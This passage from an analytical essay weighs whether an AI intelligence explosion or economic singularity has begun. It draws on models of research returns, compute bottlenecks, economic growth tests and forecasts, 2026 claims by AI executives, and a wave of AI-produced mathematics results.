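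| First row with the computing penalty | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | none |

In the last row, r is below 1, which rules out a runaway process. Progress could still surge, because automation would suddenly increase the workforce. If the number of effective researchers rose a hundredfold overnight, progress would at first be almost nine times as fast. It would then slow, returning to its old pace after ten or eleven months. By then AI would have advanced as much as it would in about 26 months at the old pace.

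The size of the penalty depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, better ideas and more careful experiments can replace computing power, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without more computing power eventually achieves almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two are easy to substitute. But leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size became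 more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

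The main disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a researcher who could run only small tests might have undervalued it. If small tests are usually enough, better software reduces the computing power each test needs, and the number of experiments can grow with the number of researchers. If tests have to keep up with the largest models, better software doesn't make more experiments possible, because the same improvements go into those models too. AI researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, but nobody has measured how much better.

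Even a real bottleneck can leave room for a great deal of acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If researchers and computing power have equal weight in the formula, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress six times as fast, and a million times as many would make it 24 times as fast. That limit prevents a mathematical singularity, but years of progress could still happen in months.

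Over a longer period, better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model, where it can sustain acceleration even if software alone can't. But the loop depends on factories, power stations and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

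### The time each round takes

The equation for A is also unrealistic because it treats every small improvement as taking effect immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. This is why Ord's condition for a mathematical singularity concerns the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite.

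Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in the time one round takes. With separate rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, A grows three-million-fold in fifteen months but remains finite. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. With their illustrative r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings so far would eventually double about every six months.

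Even if the rounds of AI improvement shrink toward zero length, they produce a mathematical singularity only if infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that runs it, but the gains are limited unless the model itself changes. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, though it isn't clear how much time either can save.

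Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up as machines replace people and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects growth to continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate before finally levelling off. Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to reach infinity in finite time, which a minimum round length would rule out. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months or less, which Ord's result allows. The result is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that date the arrival of infinite capabilities, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because, as Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers even if the curve kept its shape.

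### How much AI research AI already does

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots used to write short pieces of code that people copied into their files, while agents now write and edit entire files. The table lists Anthropic's figures, as reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, alongside the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026.

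| Measure | Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Anthropic | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research and development work done by AI with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| How often AI made a better research decision than a person | Anthropic | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
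| Success on research tasks that take people two to four hours | OpenAI | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative, because they concern whole pieces of work. The share of code written by AI can rise much faster than the pace of research. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of that writing, the researcher saves 24% of the day and works at most 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic found that the amount of code its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

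These figures describe how far AI has replaced people, which affects research effort, E, but they don't measure the returns ratio, r, which describes how much the software improves when effort increases and how much harder the next improvement then becomes. AI could do all of a company's research while r was 0.5, and progress would surge and then fade. Or r could be 1.5 today without causing an explosion, because people still do too much of the work for better software to increase research effort in proportion. Li and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's figure, published in an earlier report in September, that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers.

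A rapid increase in AI labour may even be evidence of low returns. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effective research effort grew by a similar factor and the pace of software progress only doubled, each extra unit of effort achieved little. However, the share may have started so close to zero that total effort hardly changed. Outsiders can't tell, because no company publishes what it spends on running AI researchers.

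To estimate r properly, economists would need that figure, spending on staff and experiments, and the rate at which software efficiency improves. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. The companies are best placed to run these experiments, since testing whether small-scale results hold at full scale takes enough computing power to train a leading model.

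Even an observer who knew the starting pace of research and saw every improvement might take a long time to distinguish accelerating research from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues derived a formula for the number of improvements such an observer would need to see. With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and improvements of 5% each, it gives about 45 improvements for a 5% risk of error either way. These would take nearly ten of the 17 months before the model reaches infinity.

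## Tests against economic statistics

Outsiders can't easily check how fast research is moving inside AI companies, but economic statistics are public and should show the effects of a singularity. If machines take over most work and keep getting better at it, output should grow much faster, and more of the income should go to whoever owns the machines. Kurzweil expected such effects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his 2005 claim that the debts people then worried about would "seem like a molehill by 2040".

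Computing can become much cheaper without speeding up economic growth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing by about 2% a year. Economists weight each product by how much people spend on it, so even enormous progress in one product adds little to growth if that spending is small.

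### Two routes to an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2015) argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that an economic singularity depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. The elasticity of substitution again measures this, here as how strongly consumers (the demand side) or producers (the supply side) shift toward whatever gets cheaper.

On the demand side, suppose people buy only information and handicrafts. Producers of information become 10% more productive every year, and craftsmen never improve. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more of the cheaper information that it takes up a growing part of their spending, and total growth approaches 10% a year. If it is below 1, spending drifts toward handicrafts and growth fades. The ratio of the two spending shares changes at the rate

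(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

where σ is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth. With σ = 1.25, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers made up about 2% of US consumption in 2000, and this rate would have brought them to 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly what happened. But they would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

The drift toward handicrafts is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol first described using string quartets. Harford (2025) gives the example of farming in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*. Farming has become so productive that people now spend most of their money on other things, so doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

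The economist John Quiggin had made a similar argument in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a review of Kurzweil's book that he republished in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. If the elasticity of demand for computation is above 1, a growing share of the economy grows at the pace of Moore's law. If it is below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. Only a value very close to 1 produces the steady growth of recent decades, and Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He thought the true value was slightly above 1. He also suggested why it might stay near 1. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing power, so even exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady gains.

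On the supply side, businesses replace workers with information capital, meaning computers and software. If the elasticity (σ) is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and growth has no upper limit because information capital helps to produce more information capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity therefore doesn't require Good's loop. It also doesn't require infinite output, since Nordhaus used a threshold of 20% growth a year.

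### Nordhaus's seven tests

The 2015 working paper applies one demand-side test and six supply-side tests to US data that end between 2012 and 2014. The journal version appeared in 2021.

| What Nordhaus measured | Expected near a singularity | US data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods that get cheaper | growing share | shares fell slightly, 1929–2012 | negative |
| Productivity growth | speeds up | 1.3% a year on average since 1949, declining slightly | negative |
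| Capital's share of income | rises toward 100% | up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | positive, 80% in about 2100 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | falls ever faster | fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | negative |
| Capital per unit of output | rises rapidly | fell 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rises toward 100% | software and research rose from 1.5% in 1960 to 5.2% in 2012 | positive, more than 100 years away |
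| Wages | grow ever faster | growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated capital's share to 80% because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. He put a margin of 20 years on the resulting date of 2100, but the choice of trend can change the date by more than that. Since 1990 capital's share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year, a rate that would delay reaching 80% by more than a century. He also warned that some of the rise might come from housing or data errors rather than computers.

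Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued at the time that official statistics missed much of what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus answered that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and its benefits then show up in what those businesses produce. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, the error in the total would be

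0.025 × 10 = 0.25 points a year

The working paper gives 0.025 points, apparently a decimal error for 0.25. The corrected figure is about a fifth of average productivity growth, which is not trivial but is too small to hide growth of anything like 20%. The tests that use shares of income or capital hardly depend on price measurements.

A more serious weakness is that the tests measure how well computers replaced people when computers could do very little of what people do. AI that could do most jobs would raise the elasticity. Nordhaus's extrapolations therefore show where the old trend was leading, but are little help in predicting how soon AI might break it.

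The wage test could also wrongly count against a singularity, because wages could fall during one. Wages soar in Nordhaus's main simulation because workers remain imperfect substitutes for machines. In another version, machines can replace unskilled workers completely, and those workers' wages fall along with the price of machines.

### Slower growth and harder ideas

Nordhaus discusses the work of Robert Gordon, who argued in 2012 and 2015 that the leading economies may grow more slowly because fundamental inventions are becoming rarer. In answer to Varian, Gordon argued that statistics have always missed part of the value of new products, and missed far more when those products were things like indoor plumbing and antibiotics, so correcting the whole record would make the recent slowdown look worse. This is good evidence that computers had not brought about a singularity by 2015, but much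 weaker evidence about a technology that could itself produce inventions.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research effort new ideas take. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. For the whole US economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep growth constant. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling for long, since the population is growing slowly and many capable people already work in research. Without another source of researchers, growth should slow.

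AI could be that source, in which case the figures for chips are encouraging for people who expect acceleration. If computing power doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to computing power, it would have risen far faster than the difficulty of the work. In the whole economy, by contrast, 2% annual growth raises income per person by only about 30% in the 13 years it takes research effort to double, so an AI workforce that grew no faster than income would not keep up. Falling research productivity is therefore much stronger evidence against a general acceleration than against one confined to computing.

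### Explosive growth and the slowest tasks

In standard growth theory, growth can become explosive if machines can replace workers completely. Normally, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of people available to operate machines is limited. If machines did all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. If they also produced output worth their own price every year, an economy that reinvested 30% of its output would grow by 30% a year, before accounting for wear and tear, even without new inventions.

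*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that "explosive" economic growth usually means 30% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave such growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. Economists cited in the review disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while in one model of the world after AGI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

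The main reply is that the tasks that improve most slowly limit overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such tasks weak links, and their standard example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. In Jones's example, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer, because everything else would still need doing.

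The table extends this example, using a simple model with an elasticity of one half between tasks. If a fraction s of all work becomes free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If the freed workers can all move to the remaining tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − s)². The growth rates show how much AI would add each year if the change took 15 years.

| Share of work that becomes free | Output, workers stay idle | Yearly growth | Output, workers move | Yearly growth |
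|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% | 1.04 times | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 36% |

Weak links are therefore compatible with double-digit growth, but only if AI takes over most of the work within a couple of decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise says that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, since someone who damages one link can break the chain.

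Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, so productivity on a task grows faster once a machine takes it over. Automation accounted for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

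The results of their simulations depend heavily on how fast AI spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, which assumes something like Moore's law in every task, growth reaches 13% by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because the author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

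Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also found that the Baumol effect was less of an obstacle than expected. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, large accelerations occurred more easily than its researchers had thought. They treat this as a qualitative result and do not use the model to predict exact growth rates. The disagreement is thus mostly about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, including physical ones, and past growth rates can't settle that.

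### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median forecast in every group was annual US growth of about 2.5%, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7–2.0%.

The researchers then asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, but they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55%. The economists attributed about half of that drop, or ten million jobs, to AI.

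The answers differed more because people disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI than because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Showing economists better AI may therefore do little to change their growth forecasts. The economists cited adoption delays, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are more optimistic about AI than most economists and think its capabilities are already exploding, but they consider 4–5% growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth above 10% would require fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines take over, enough buyers and investors, no ruinous cyberattacks, and AI that automates research itself. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15%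 in every year through 2033. They also quote much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
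| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | 13% | 6 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | under 3 years |
| Douglas, for the 2030s | 100% | 1 year |

The forecast of 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with the scenario behind it, although economists know much more than engineers about why earlier inventions took so long to affect output. If machines could do most physical and mental tasks as cheaply and reliably as people, any business that used them could make very large gains. Growth would stay at 3.5% for decades only if laws, habits or a few tasks that are hard to automate prevented nearly all of those gains.

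### Productivity, prices and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures update some of Nordhaus's tests. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimates that US output per hour rose by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero once the effect of heavy investment was removed. This second measure is closer to the one Nordhaus used, so his productivity test still does not point to a singularity.

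Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), based on analysis done mostly in June 2026. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes older than generative AI. The effects on employment look small so far, apart from some signs of an effect among young workers and in a few narrow occupations.

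Nordhaus's test for a singularity requires falling prices, but data centre construction has pushed up the price of memory chips, and software has also become more expensive. These increases count against a singularity, though the test may mislead when one is approaching, because a rush to build machines would at first raise the price of their parts. The same construction boom probably increases information capital's share of all capital, which Nordhaus would count as evidence for a singularity.

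AI adoption is rising quickly from a low base. Mint cites a tracker in which 41% of American workers had used generative AI at work, while Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. Revenue has grown faster, but the $100 billion a year that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 would equal only about 0.3% of US GDP, even if all of it came from Americans. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach almost 9% of GDP by mid-2029.

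In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, published in November 2026, Quiggin returned to the question of whether revenue can keep growing like that, this time for the tokens that AI companies sell, which are rapidly getting cheaper. He thought AI was slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, and he linked to a chart in which spending on tokens had levelled off. If spending stays flat while prices fall, the elasticity of demand is about 1, which is the knife-edge in the title. A short pause is weak evidence, though, because customers may need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

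### Whether the statistics would change in time

Economists disagree about how much AI spending has contributed to growth. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates for 2025 that range from 92% of US growth to almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from imports. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre, and GDP excludes the part that is imported. Measuring how much AI adds to its users' productivity is far harder. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate interviewed in Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data.

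Nordhaus expected plenty of warning, and in his simulation capital's share of income rises for decades before growth takes off. A faster change would leave much less time. Suppose growth went from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16% in successive years. Nordhaus's productivity chart uses five-year averages, and the average would be only 3.6% in the year growth reached 8%. Yearly figures would show more, but 4% growth could be an ordinary boom, so the first clear sign would be the 8% figure, about a year before growth reached 16%.

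The statistics could also lag well behind the technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade patients to trust it. The low rate of intensive use among firms fits this argument, but the rapid rise in AI revenue fits it less well. Capable AI could also do some of the reorganizing itself.

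Slow adoption would delay an economic singularity much more than an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for hospitals, schools or builders to change. Superhuman AI could therefore exist for years while GDP grew by 2 or 3% a year. Flat productivity figures can rule out that the economy as a whole has already taken off, but not that superhuman AI exists.

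## Claims that the singularity has already begun

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun, though economic statistics showed no takeoff that year. Their claim is about the present, so it should be possible to check it now, but they used the word "singularity" in different senses, and some never defined it.

### What the speakers meant

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He expected daily life to feel fairly normal because people quickly get used to each new ability. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code without help. He described progress as one smooth curve, with the singularity happening bit by bit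 and people merging with machines slowly.

Altman's takeoff is much closer to Kurzweil's steady exponential than to Good's explosion. Like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", it has no identifiable starting point, so the claim that it has begun is almost impossible to disprove. Altman wrote that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, but rightly concludes that feeling close to a critical point is not evidence of being at one.

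Altman was blunter on a podcast released on 25 July 2026: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presents this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but none of the remarks it quotes go that far. Three days before the podcast's release, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity". According to Fortune (2026), he was responding to a post about recent AI advances. He did not define the term, so it is unclear what evidence would disprove his claim.

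Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. The foothills claim would be false only if progress levelled off before any singularity arrived. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* also lists Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among those who declared the singularity, but in March Huang said that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". Huang's two statements are compatible, because a person can think that machines have caught up with people without expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

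### Clark's lecture to the IMF

The fullest case that the singularity has begun came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. In his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. He said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun.

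Clark started from the long fall in research productivity and argued that AI changes the situation because it can now do some of the researchers' work. This happened first in software, and he said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expects science and robotics to go the same way. His examples from 2026 were solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses and drug candidates designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He stressed that all of these come from the same underlying technology, which would mean one better model could speed up many fields at once.

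According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark then said in the lecture that a government or company could run thousands of copies of an expert instead of training people for years, and that the copies' discoveries would improve the infrastructure that better AI needs. He cited a "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9% a year, or less if part of the rise is inflation. Such growth would be extraordinary, but it is less than half of the 20% that Nordhaus used as the threshold for an economic singularity.

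Clark's examples show that AI has contributed to several fields, but not that science as a whole has sped up, which his definition requires. Most of the lecture is about what he expects to happen next. He also does not seem to mean that AI already builds its own successors. In an earlier conversation recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the date for recursive self-improvement.

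### The replies

TechCentral (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman" when asked whether the singularity had arrived. He pointed to Altman's forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good answer if the podcast remark was a claim about self-improving AI, but it doesn't address the slow merger that Altman had described a year before. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

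Bostrom compared the moment to falling through a black hole's event horizon, where the person falling notices no change. If that is right, nobody living through the singularity can refute the claim that it has begun. But people can check another of his claims, that there are only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after training. He compared these systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day at the job. This limitation probably slows a feedback loop more than it prevents one, since a company can train its next model on what the last one discovered.

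The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity. He takes it to be a step beyond AGI, and calls the idea that AI has passed that point "laughable". His test for AGI is a list of ten tasks drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and legal briefs that cite no invented cases. The list is useful for judging whether AI matches people at everything, but in his 1959 lecture Good required only a machine good enough to design a better one, which doesn't have to include the ability to write films. The economist Ajay Agrawal's reply that AI systems "do not want anything" doesn't refute Good's argument either, because machines can still design better machines if people supply the goal.

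### The wave of results in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for the claim, because the results are public and a computer can check many of them.

| 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture, open since 1946 | counterexample from OpenAI |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable 5 |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | solution from an OpenAI model in 88 hours |
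| October | 372 problems from most areas of mathematics | full or partial solutions from OpenAI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859 | proof by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the organizations behind Lean and its main library say they have "full confidence" in the proof.

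Such work has become cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result in the October release very roughly at $100 to $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so by that count the model fully solved around 6% of them. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve.

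A fairer measure needs a list of problems that no AI company chose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many were solved each year. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is a yearly rate 16 times the previous one-year record of four.

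Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. This is evidence against some sceptics' suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight. The ranking measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance, but a 16-fold jump is far too large for the choice of ranking to explain.

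The rate at which problems are solved will eventually fall, however capable AI becomes, because few good problems are available. Famous problems had piled up for generations, and a system that becomes slightly better than the best people can solve many of them in a short time, even if it is improving at a steady rate. At most 68 of the 100 are left, and at the recent pace they would run out in about 13 months. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that people are now mining good problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few are worth solving (Tao, 2026).

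Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, and the proof checker Lean rejects all of them. Biologists have no such filter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI's advantage will be smaller in fields that depend more on experiment, because only experiments can decide between equally consistent theories. Theoretical computer science, which is as deductive as mathematics, has already had a similar wave of results.

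In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's more worrying argument that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This seems right for some AI research, since a program can measure within minutes whether new code trains a small model faster. But some ideas have to be tested in the largest models, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence about that part of the research.

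The theorems themselves have not yet sped up anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, but it improves on the standard method so slightly that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas.

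### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the people who announced the singularity sell AI. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That was about a month after Clark's lecture and one day before Alpöge's announcement. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls mathematics an unusual form of marketing for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the executives were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

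A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who funded it. Huang's company profits from excitement about AI as much as any, yet he dismissed the singularity. The speakers' interests matter most where outsiders can't check the evidence. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that the companies will at first hold much of the evidence on self-improvement, so the public will partly depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

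### Three definitions applied to 2026

By Good's definition, the singularity has begun if AI improves AI in a self-sustaining loop. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but people still choose most research problems, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is very uncertain. According to Shivam, Anthropic itself says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that its models remain much weaker at choosing goals. Russell, Yampolskiy and Marcus are therefore right that nobody has shown such a loop, and Altman's "larval version" and Bostrom's "first stirrings" are reasonable descriptions of what exists.

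The South African investor Steven Boykey Sidley proposes a test, telling TechCentral that Claude will design and write its own next version, with human oversight "only at the edges". One such handover would be impressive but would not be enough to show that the singularity has begun, because the improvement after it might be smaller. Stronger evidence would be several generations built almost without people, with software improving faster each time even though spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before. Release dates are weaker evidence because a company can shorten the gaps by releasing smaller improvements. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 and 73 days for the next two steps, and has averaged about 60 days between releases in 2026.

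Vinge's definition depends on whether people can still predict what comes next. They predicted progress in mathematics badly. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. But forecasters who always expect progress too late can adjust for that, so repeated errors in one direction do not make the future unpredictable. Some people also foresaw the broad change long ago. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* recounts that in 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would completely revolutionize pure mathematics within a century, after a short golden age in which mathematicians and computers worked together.

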